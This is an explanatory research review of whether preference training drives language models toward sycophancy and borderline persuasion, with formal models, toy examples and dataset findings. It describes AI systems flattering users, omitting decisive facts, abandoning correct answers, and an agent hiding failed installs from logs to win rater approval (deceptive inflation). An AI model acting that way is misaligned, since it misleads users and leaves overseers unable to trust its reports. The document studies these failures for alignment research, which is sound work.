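# Do preference-trained language models drift toward borderline persuasion?

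## What the claim is and how preference training works

Companies build AI chatbots partly through preference training. People compare or rate a model's replies, and further training makes the model give more replies like the ones they preferred. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference training helps turn a program that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. It also ties the assistant's behavior to what people like when asked, and people sometimes like things they later object to.

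Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant about a laptop. The assistant accurately praises the screen, weight and price but doesn't mention that the battery lasts only three hours. The customer likes the answer, gives it five stars and buys the laptop. A week later, the battery runs out on a train and she wants her money back. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar customer, who is pleased with optimistic advice but later regrets the purchase. They call this "positive illusion", which means inventing or exaggerating good points while omitting or downplaying bad ones. If the company trains the assistant on the five-star rating, the training data won't include the customer's later regret.

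The claim generalizes from that customer and has three parts: training rewards some influence that raters accept, those raters would reject the same influence on considered judgement, and models therefore shift toward that kind of influence. A rater is anyone whose judgement trains or tests the model, usually a paid annotator. Considered judgement is what raters would say if they knew the relevant facts, had enough time and paid attention to how the reply influenced them.

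Any of these parts can be false while the others are true. Raters may accept a forceful argument, think it over for a week and still be glad of it. Or they may approve of things they would later reject, but so rarely that the model never shifts toward producing them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes having an incentive for a behavior from acting on it. A system has an incentive for a behavior if that behavior raises its reward in training. It may still not act on the incentive because there is too little data, the training is too short or the model is too weak. The first two parts of the claim describe an incentive, while the third describes behavior and needs its own evidence.

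### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the classic recipe for preference training, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. They began with GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next piece of internet text, and fine-tuned it on replies written by paid annotators. This gave them a starting model that answered in roughly the right way.

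Then came the comparisons. For each prompt an annotator saw between four and nine of the model's replies and ranked them. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, so one sitting yields a good deal of data. The team used the pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two of them matches the odds that an annotator prefers one reply to the other:

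$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of replies A and B. If the rewards are equal, each reply wins half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, A wins about 73 percent of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88 percent.

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so no particular score marks where a reply becomes acceptable. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen reply in the data is only the better of those offered, and that all of them may be wrong. A comparison alone also doesn't record why the annotator chose a reply. If an annotator prefers the laptop answer that omits the battery because it sounds more encouraging, the resulting pair looks the same as one in which the winner was clearer or more accurate.

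In the last step the model writes replies to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Pushed too far, this exploits the reward model's mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the starting model. In its basic form, training maximizes the average of

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

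where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $\pi$ the probability of that reply under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

The penalty depends on how far the model moves from the starting model, whether or not the change is an improvement. Raising a reply's probability from 30 to 60 percent adds a penalty of about 0.7β on that reply, while raising another from 0.1 to 60 percent adds about 6.4β. Training can therefore amplify habits the starting model already has with little penalty. Carroll and colleagues note that models trained on internet text seem to pick up persuasive and manipulative ways of writing, so selective emphasis is probably one of these habits.

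Optimization pressure is how strongly a method pushes toward high-reward replies. A smaller β increases it. Developers can also apply pressure without further training through best-of-N selection, in which they sample N replies and keep the one the reward model scores highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses one formal model to analyze how both methods affect sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

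Developers use different versions of preference training. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the classic version alongside direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Developers also repeat the process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, says that production teams keep revising their preference data, safety policies and reward models. A bias in what people approve of can therefore affect the model several times, though each round also gives developers another chance to notice it.

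### Whose approval

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chose them with a screening test and gave them detailed written instructions. These annotators mostly judged responses to prompts that other people had written, and the team acknowledged that they might misread what a user wanted. The team put helpfulness to the user first during training, but asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Paid annotators also don't live with the results of the answers they approve, as the buyer in the laptop example would.

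User feedback is approval from the people using a product, typically a thumbs-up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says it appeals to developers because it is free, fits their commercial interest in satisfied users, and lets them tailor a model to each person. But users give this feedback when the conversation ends, usually before they experience its consequences, and they have no instructions for judging it. A developer can keep user feedback separate from preference judgments. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat system in production, describes a preference reward model alongside separate models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or keep chatting.

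A simulated rater is a language model that stands in for a person. Developers use such AI feedback in real training because it scales, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions the risk that the judging model passes on its own biases. Researchers also use simulated customers, as Liang and colleagues did in their marketplace experiments, to study how approval affects a model without misleading real people. The conclusions those studies can support depend on how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones. Outsiders cannot easily check which mix of signals shaped a given product, and Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

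### Borderline influence

Most influence is harmless and much of it is welcome, but the line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes the two by process. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and respects the person's autonomy, whereas manipulation deliberately bypasses or belittles the person's capacity to reason. This distinction works well enough for clear cases.

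The assistant might recommend the laptop in three ways. It could mention the three-hour battery and argue that this hardly matters to someone who works at a desk, which is a fair argument however persuasive it is. It could make only true statements about the screen, weight and price, and leave out the battery. Or it could claim that 94 percent of owners get a full day from one charge, a figure it made up.

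Borderline influence is influence that informed people cannot firmly class as legitimate persuasion or as manipulation. Only the selectively true answer fits this definition. The invented statistic may well get past a rater who does not check it, but it still breaks a clear standard, because anyone who learns where the figure came from will call it a violation.

The selective answer is contested even when all the facts are known. If it misleads, it is paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, but people can disagree about how much an adviser owes a customer who did not ask. Philosophers disagree too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys several accounts of manipulation, which lead to different conclusions about the laptop answer. Some treat manipulation as trickery, which includes drawing attention to the wrong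 things, and by that test the answer looks manipulative. Others treat it as bypassing reason, but the customer reasoned from true premises. A third group treats it as a form of pressure, which the adviser did not apply.

The same entry allows that even accurate information might be manipulative because of what it includes. This is awkward because every answer leaves something out. Some defenders of nudges (small steers in how a choice is presented) argue that a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, so picking the order on purpose cannot be manipulative. The entry gives a counterexample: a passenger on a packed subway car uses the inevitable jostling as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door. The fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse all deliberate influence, but it also does not settle which flaws an assistant should mention. If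 the customer had said that she travels a lot, silence about the battery would be close to plain deception, but few people would mind if the assistant had left out a faint hum from the fan.

### Boundary-seeking and rater error

If preference training does move models toward influence that people later reject, there are two quite different explanations for it.

Boundary-seeking is the movement of trained behavior into the unclear zone of a vague standard because reward is highest there. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describes an earlier, related idea. When designers forbid a bad plan, a search for the best-scoring plan tends to settle on the most similar plan that the prohibition doesn't cover, so the designers end up forbidding one plan after another. The entry compares this to people who respond to a new law by complying with its letter and little more.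 The pattern continues only if the search still favors whatever made the forbidden plan attractive, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the similar plans, and the designers have no complete specification of what they value.

Advice in ordinary language clearly meets the last two conditions, but the first is less certain. The analogy is also loose because preference training uses a score, whereas the entry describes a prohibition with a definite edge. Boundary-seeking would occur only if that score peaked in the unclear zone, so raters would have to penalize the invented statistic and also prefer the selective answer to the frank one. If they instead marked down everything that seemed slightly misleading, as they might, reward would peak well inside permitted territory, and more optimization pressure would move the model away from the border.

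Rater error occurs when raters approve a reply that breaks their own standard, either because they lack the facts, time, skill or attention to notice or because they are biased. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) locate this error by separating three quantities: true correctness, which usually takes expert judges with no time limit to establish; the rating a person actually gives, often in a hurry and using shortcuts; and the automatic proxy that developers build to imitate such ratings. The model optimizes the proxy, including the raters' weaknesses it has picked up. Rater error can occur even when the standard is clear, and the rater would agree that the answer is wrong if she saw why.

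Williams and colleagues list reasons why users in particular give faulty feedback. Some enjoy having their opinions confirmed, some think only of the short term, and many cannot see the results of the chatbot's actions, such as whether a booking went through. They also mention people who reward harmful behavior on purpose.

Neither rater error nor a vague standard requires the model to intend anything; an incentive and sufficient training are enough. Both can produce high approval followed by complaints, but their remedies differ. Giving raters facts, time and expertise reduces their errors, but it may leave the standard vague, in which case somebody has to write a clearer rule.

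### Why people change their minds

When a rater approves of a reply and later rejects it, the reason for the change matters more than the change itself. The laptop customer changed her mind because she learned a new fact. Liang and colleagues distinguish between the foresight value and the hindsight value of a choice. Foresight value is what a person expects from the choice at the end of the conversation, given beliefs that the assistant has just helped to form. Hindsight value takes account of what then happens. A lower hindsight value suggests that the customer lacked information when she gave her rating. It does not show what she thinks of selective answers as such, and it can also follow blameless advice if a good laptop happens to break.

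In a variation of this story, the customer has read the specifications and knows all about the battery. The assistant truthfully says that most people in her profession carry newer machines, and it keeps returning to the point. She buys the laptop and rates the conversation highly. That evening, having learned nothing new about the product, she decides that she dislikes the assistant's method. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure commonly operate openly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so a customer who knows the facts can still object to how she was persuaded.

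Only disapproval of the method bears directly on a vague standard. In practice, the two reasons for disapproval often occur together, because a customer who discovers the battery problem also discovers that the assistant withheld it. To separate them, a researcher would have to give raters all the facts first, record their approval, and then ask them to consider how the reply had influenced them.

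### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show when optimization would amplify a bias in ratings, but not whether real raters have that bias. Analyses of preference data look for it in the replies people reward, but they don't measure how the trained model behaves. That requires training experiments. Experiments with human raters can test whether a model gets better at winning approval it does not deserve, while those with simulated raters show what would happen if people responded as the simulation does.

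The natural way to test whether people's approval lasts is to have them rate the same response again after they have learned more or reconsidered it. Persuasion trials measure how much a model changes people's minds, but fair arguments also change minds, so a rise in persuasiveness does not by itself show a drift toward borderline persuasion. Records of deployed systems cover real users and commercial training, which no experiment fully reproduces, but companies change several things at once, and outsiders can rarely tell which change caused an effect.

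## What theory predicts, and how the two explanations could be told apart

Two mathematical results are relevant to the claim. One assumes that people's ratings are biased and shows when training increases that bias. The other concerns raters who see only part of what the model did. Neither covers vague standards, so comparing boundary-seeking with rater error requires another, much simpler model. That model also suggests how to tell the two explanations apart in real data.

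### How training enlarges a habit

The training objective described earlier, reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model, has an exact solution if the model can represent any distribution over replies. Shapira and colleagues build on that solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s\, r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the optimization, which rises as the penalty weight $\beta$ falls. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{sr}$, then divides by $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{sr}$ over the starting model's replies, so that the new probabilities add up to one. If one reply scores one point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 2.7 at strength 1 and about 7.4 at strength 2. A reply that the starting model would never give still has zero probability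 after training, so in this idealized picture training selects among habits the model already has.

Now let $g(x,y)$ measure some feature of a reply, for instance 1 if it endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The main theorem gives the change in the average of $g$:

$$\text{average after} - \text{average before} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(g,\ e^{sr}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance is taken over the starting model's replies. If replies with the feature have larger weights $e^{sr}$ on average than replies without it, the covariance is positive and training makes the feature more common. Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, but the theorem holds for any bounded feature, so $g$ could also mark shopping advice that leaves out the battery.

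When the feature is either present or absent, the formula becomes easier to read. If a share $q$ of the starting model's replies has it, the change is

$$\frac{q(1-q)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average weight of replies with the feature and $m_0$ that of replies without it. Suppose a starting model agrees with a false belief 30 percent of the time, agreement earns a reward of 1, correction earns 0, and the strength is 1. Agreement then rises to

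$$\frac{0.3 \times e}{0.3 \times e + 0.7} \approx 0.54$$

From a starting rate of 1 percent, the same reward and strength raise agreement only to about 2.7 percent. The odds of agreement grow by the same factor in both cases, but $q(1-q)$ is 0.21 in the earlier case and 0.0099 in this one. Training therefore changes the rate less when the model rarely agrees to begin with. This protection weakens as the strength increases. At strength 5, a starting rate of 1 percent rises to 60 percent.

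Best-of-N selection follows a similar law, except that the weight on a reply depends on its rank among the starting model's replies, not on how much it outscores them. If every agreeing reply outscores every correcting one, even slightly, picking the best of four replies raises a 30 percent agreement rate to 76 percent and a 1 percent rate to about 4 percent.

Under weak pressure, agreement spreads if agreeing replies earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Under stronger pressure, comparing averages can give the wrong direction, because $e^{sr}$ gives enormous weight to rare, very high scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing reply scores 1 and nearly every correcting reply scores 0, apart from a few outstanding ones. If, for example, one correcting reply in a hundred scores 5 and agreement starts at 30 percent, agreement rises to 39 percent at strength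 0.5, then falls to 32 percent at strength 1 and about 1 percent at strength 2. The reverse is also possible. If raters dislike most selective answers but love a few very polished ones, light training would make selective answers rarer and heavy training could make them more common again. A measurement at one strength therefore does not settle the direction at another.

### Where the reward gap comes from

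The reward model learns from pairs of replies. Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing and one correcting reply, can lead it to score one group higher than the other. Shapira and colleagues average the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, across these pairs. If raters' choices fit the formula that the reward model uses, this average equals the difference in mean reward between the groups. The gap of 1 in the example above therefore corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing reply about 73 percent of the time. In that example, this moderate preference is enough to raise agreement from 30 to 54 percent.

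Counting wins is not enough, however, because log odds give more weight to lopsided results. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are tactful and win 60 percent of their comparisons with corrections, while one in ten is blatant flattery and loses 99 percent. Raters then choose the agreeing reply in 54 percent of mixed pairs, yet its average log odds are slightly negative, so very weak pressure would reduce agreement a little. But at strength 1, a model that starts with 27 percent tactful agreement, 3 percent blatant flattery and 70 percent correction ends up with 37 percent, 0.03 percent and 63 percent. Blatant flattery almost disappears while tactful agreement spreads, and a study that counted the two together would miss most of this change.

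Real choices do not fit the formula perfectly. It requires log odds to add up, so that A's lead over B plus B's lead over C equals A's lead over C. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) tested this on about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two language models' answers. The share of the pattern that no single set of scores could reproduce was 4.2 percent, compared with the 2.5 percent that chance alone would produce on average. The misfit is statistically clear but small, and it might come partly from pooling many prompts and voters.

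Small errors in the reward model need not matter much. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap still favors agreement if the average log odds exceed a bound set by the model's average error. If all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent and the model is off by two percentage points on average, the bound is about 0.22, equivalent to agreeing replies winning 55 or 56 percent of the time.

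Larger misfits can reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. In an example from Xing, reply A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. Raters examine some pairs more attentively than others, so 60 percent might prefer A to B, 60 percent A to C, and 88 percent B to C. The majority is right about each pair, but the fitted rewards put B above A because B's large margin over C raises its score. A model trained on those rewards would drift toward B.

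The theory also predicts that it matters who rates the replies. People may favor a reply because it matches their own beliefs, and a rater who also wrote the prompt holds any misconception it contains. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that having people rate replies to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than using independent annotators. If they are right, user feedback is the riskier signal, since users always rate replies to their own prompts.

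These theorems rely on strong idealizations: unlimited comparison data, a reward model flexible enough to fit that data as well as the formula allows, and an optimizer that finds the exact solution for each prompt separately. In practice, training a network on one prompt changes its answers to others. Reward models also make mistakes, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that training can move a model toward answers that its reward model scores unreliably. A model could in this way learn a style of persuasion that no rater approved, which would be neither boundary-seeking nor rater error.

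Within its limits, the mathematics shows that training will tend to spread a kind of influence if raters favor it and the starting model already uses it. Whether raters do favor it has to be measured. Shapira and colleagues found reward gaps favoring agreement on roughly 30 to 40 percent of their test prompts, and they derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the effect. But their theorems take the reward as given, so the result is the same whether raters approved of a reply because the standard is vague or because they missed something.

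### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes in detail one cause of rater error, which is that raters see only part of what an AI does. When an AI agent installs software or searches the web, for example, the rater sees only a log or a final answer. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. Standard preference training treats this judgement as if the rater had seen everything. With enough data, it therefore rewards how good the work looks to the rater rather than how good it is.

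Looks and reality can differ in two directions. Overestimation error, $E^+$, is the average amount by which work looks better than it is, counting zero where it doesn't. Underestimation error, $E^-$, is the average amount by which it looks worse. By definition,

$$\text{how good it looks} - \text{how good it is} = E^+ - E^-$$

If no model is both truly best and best-looking to the rater, the best-looking model looks better than the truly best one but is actually worse. The gap between how good it looks and how good it is must therefore be larger. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the rater must overestimate the best-looking model more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call an increase in overestimation that makes a model look better "deceptive inflation", and a decrease in underestimation that makes the model truly worse "overjustification". Their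 theorem that the best-looking model must show at least one of these assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. The argument extends to direct preference optimization.

Lang and colleagues' example of inflation is an agent that installs graphics software and can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. An empty log might mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried the installation. Suppose an untouched system is worth 0, an openly reported failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. A rater who thinks hiding is only 10 percent likely values the empty log at −0.6, well above the reported failure, so training on such ratings favors hiding. If the rater thinks hiding is 90 percent likely, the empty log's value falls to −5.4, and training favors reporting the failure. In small experiments with simulated raters, Lang and colleagues found that the agent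 switched behavior at exactly the threshold their theory predicted.

Overjustification comes from raters who are too suspicious. An agent that has installed a package correctly may produce a long log that nobody wants to read, because the rater would otherwise assume the agent had skipped the job. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting proving they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

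The laptop buyer is in a similar position to the rater with the empty log. If most buyers assume the battery is fine when it isn't mentioned, a response that leaves out the battery problem will be rated higher than one that discloses it.

Training could in principle correct for the rater's limited view. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated settings by giving the learning algorithm an exact description of what the rater believed. The algorithm found the best behavior in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The remaining failure has a general cause. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off the error messages, so no number of such comparisons can reveal how much the rater would mind losing the messages.

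The result assumes a single rater with fixed values who weighs every possibility correctly. No person does this, though real raters' mistakes would probably make the problem worse. A more important limitation is that the theorem compares the model that looks best to the rater with the one that is actually best, not with the model before training. A model could become more honest throughout its training and still end up less honest than it might have been. The theorem therefore shows where training pressure leads in the limit, but not whether a given round of training makes a model worse.

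### An invented example of each explanation

A toy model with invented numbers can show how a vague standard differs from a missed fact. Let $p$ be how much pressure a reply puts on the reader to reach a conclusion, from 0 to 10. (This is different from optimization pressure on a language model.) A bare list of specifications would be near 0 and a fabricated statistic near 10.

Raters accept every reply up to 4 and reject every reply from 8 upward. In between, the standard is unclear, and the share who accept falls in a straight line. An accepted reply earns approval of $e^{0.5p}$, on the assumption that people find a forceful answer more satisfying than a limp one, and a rejected reply earns nothing. In the unclear zone the expected reward is

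$$R(p) = \frac{8-p}{4}\; e^{0.5p}$$

This reward is about 7.4 at $p = 4$, 9.1 at 5, 10.0 at 6 and 8.3 at 7. It is highest at 6, where half of the raters accept. Training toward it would produce boundary-seeking, because it would pull a mild model up from 2 and an extreme one down from 9 until both settled in the middle of the unclear zone.

Whether the best reply lies inside the unclear zone depends on how wide the zone is and how fast approval grows with $p$. If the zone runs from 4 to 8 and approval grows as $e^{0.5p}$, going from 4 to 5 raises approval by about 65 percent and loses a quarter of the raters, so pressing harder raises the total. If the zone runs only from 4 to 5, the same step loses raters much faster, and the best $p$ is 4. The best $p$ is also 4 if the zone still runs from 4 to 8 but approval grows only as $e^{0.2p}$. When approval grows as $e^{kp}$, the best reply lies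 inside the zone only if the zone is wider than $1/k$. That threshold is 2 for $e^{0.5p}$ and 5 for $e^{0.2p}$, so a zone of width 4 is wide enough only in the first case.

So vagueness alone does not guarantee drift and can even produce caution. With the flat payoff, the best $p$ is 6 if the line is sharp at 6, but 4 if the line is blurred and centered on 6. Punishing rejected replies has a similar effect. With the steep payoff, the best $p$ falls back to 4 once the penalty for a rejection reaches about 7.4, which equals the reward for an accepted reply at 4.

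Nobody has measured how steeply approval rises with this kind of pressure, but related evidence gives some reason to doubt that it rises steeply everywhere. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that raters' preference for validating replies was weak, varied between datasets and was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

Now suppose raters have a sharp standard, accepting everything up to 4 and nothing above it, but miss some of what a reply does and perceive $p$ as $p - 2$. They therefore accept replies up to a true value of 6, which is the best $p$ under either payoff. The best $p$ was also 6 in the vague case with the steep payoff, but here every rater accepts the winning reply, though they would all reject it if they saw it clearly.

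Interventions affect the two cases differently. The table uses the steep payoff, and its "clearer rule" shrinks the unclear zone to the range from 4 to 5.

| Raters | Best *p* at the start | After informing them | After a clearer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive *p* correctly; standard unclear from 4 to 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Underestimate *p* by 2; sharp line at 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Underestimate *p* by 2; standard unclear from 4 to 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

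Real raters probably resemble those in the last row. Each remedy alone lowers the best $p$ from 8 to 6, and both together lower it to 4. An improvement after informing raters would therefore show that rater error contributed, but not that the standard was clear.

### Four tests

The toy raters came with their perceptions and standards written down. Real ratings come without that information, and Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot supply it. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice depend on a default lean, such as a liking for a familiar format, plus the true difference in value multiplied by the attention the rater gives it:

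$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \text{lean} + \text{attention} \times \text{true difference}$$

Suppose there is no lean and raters prefer one reply 52.5 percent of the time, which gives log odds of 0.1. The replies may be nearly equal, with a true difference of 0.1 and an attention of 1, or one may be much better, with a difference of 2 and an attention of 0.05. Xing calls the first comparison hard because close and the second hard because hidden. Collecting more votes gives a more precise estimate of the product of difference and attention, but it can't separate the two. A test that can separate them has to change something about the raters or measure something besides their choices.

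The most direct test is to give raters the missing facts, or the time and expertise to use them. If approval falls, they had been making errors. Having raters judge the same replies again shows how their judgement changes, and training a new model on the informed ratings shows whether its behavior changes too. If approval doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because raters may have ignored the information or lacked the skill to apply it. Pointing out an omission may also reveal to raters which answer the researcher wants.

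Researchers could test whether the standard is too vague by giving raters a clearer one, such as a rule to reject any product recommendation that omits a flaw likely to change the buyer's decision. If raters who already know the facts become less willing to approve selective answers, or agree more about which ones to reject, the old standard was too vague. But a rule that mentions omitted flaws can also lead raters to new information by prompting them to look for those flaws, so the cleanest test gives all raters the facts first and varies only the rule.

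Training should change the model's replies differently under the two explanations. Under boundary-seeking, clear violations become rarer and borderline replies more common, like the blatant and tactful flattery in the earlier example. Under rater error, violations that raters can see become rarer, while those they cannot see become more common. An uninformed rater cannot tell these patterns apart, so someone who knows the facts has to sort replies from before and after training into acceptable, contested and clearly wrong. A rise in clearly wrong replies points to rater error, and a rise in contested ones to boundary-seeking.

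It also matters whether informed raters still disagree. In the toy model, half of the informed raters accept the winning reply under the vague standard, while all of them reject it under the sharp one. Persistent disagreement among informed people is close to what "borderline" means, so the case for boundary-seeking is weak without it.

Random noise can also make raters disagree, and it is easy to mistake for vagueness. If every toy rater has a sharp line at 6 but perceives $p$ with a random error of up to 2 points either way, all of them accept at $p = 4$, none do at 8, and the share falls in a straight line in between. This acceptance curve is exactly the same as the vague standard's, even though every rater's standard is clear, and with the steep payoff the best $p$ is again 6.

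Repeated ratings by the same people help to tell the two apart. If one person judges the same reply several times without remembering the earlier verdicts, noise averages out but stable differences between people remain. The speed of a decision may also help. Xing analyzed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but response time gave some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is very different from judging whether an adviser should have mentioned a battery. Someone who finds the battery question unclear may also answer it differently on different days, which would look like noise.

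## What raters and reward models prefer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters and reward models favor agreement over candid correction. Much of the later work responds to their results.

They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument, poem or mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the error, even though each could name the right poet when asked directly.

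All five assistants had been through training on human feedback. To see whether the feedback could be responsible, the team took 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these labels:

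$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The regression predicted 71.3 percent of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed the probability that crowdworkers preferred a reply by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, even in analyses that left out parts of the data or other features, though assertiveness sometimes had a larger effect. Crowdworkers also favored truthful replies, and truthfulness conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

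Training can enlarge this six-point preference. A reply that wins 56 percent of the time has log odds of about 0.24. If a model initially agrees with a false belief 30 percent of the time and agreement earns 0.24 more reward than correction, the formula from the previous section gives 35 percent agreement at strength 1 and 59 percent at strength 5.

Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where agreeing with the user conflicts with telling the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, from claims such as "vaccines are dangerous" to subtler ones, such as the claim that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction for 95 percent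 of the misconceptions. That comparison favors the agreeing reply, because the bare correction contains no argument. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time.

Five crowdworkers then compared each agreeing reply with an explained correction. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they had no pride at stake because they had not voiced the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes most likely came from a lack of knowledge. The agreeing replies were also unusually persuasive, since each was the best of 4,096 attempts. The results are therefore better evidence of how raters handle very convincing wrong answers than of how they handle ordinary ones.

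### How strong the tilt is

Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong, but the regression did not separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made that distinction using interactions from three collections of human preferences. They had a language model label each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types, and placed each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On a test set of 299 items, the grader matched the majority of human labelers 92 percent of the time.

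In hh-rlhf, the preferred reply was more validating than the rejected one in 35.5 percent of pairs and less validating in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Excluding the many pairs in which both replies were equally validating, raters preferred the more validating reply about 59 percent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 percent in the third. Unlike the regression, these figures do not control for the replies' other qualities.

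The gaps vary a good deal with the user's claim:

| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Factual, contested | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because raters are right to like a reply that confirms a valid claim. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly in general, even when the claim is false.

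The largest number in the table comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward sycophancy more when they rate replies to their own prompts. But the support is weak, because Chatbot Arena's overall gap is slightly smaller than hh-rlhf's, and the datasets also differ in their topics, their models and what raters were asked to do.

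*ELEPHANT* (2025) breaks sycophancy in personal advice into parts. Among 1,404 requests for advice in three preference datasets, the preferred replies offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than the rejected ones, but there was no detectable difference in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem. These raters seem to have favored a gentler manner, which a good adviser might also adopt, but there is no sign that they favored replies that left the user's assumptions unchallenged.

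### When people rate flattering advice

Preference datasets mix flattery with everything else that distinguishes two replies, but experiments can vary flattery deliberately. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a single reply that either backed or criticized the poster. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds.

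Participants rated the supportive replies higher in quality in all three experiments, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, or 9 to 15 percent. In the live chats, they also trusted the supportive AI 8 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. But the same replies left them one to two points more convinced that they had been right and 0.5 to 1.3 points less willing to apologize or make amends.

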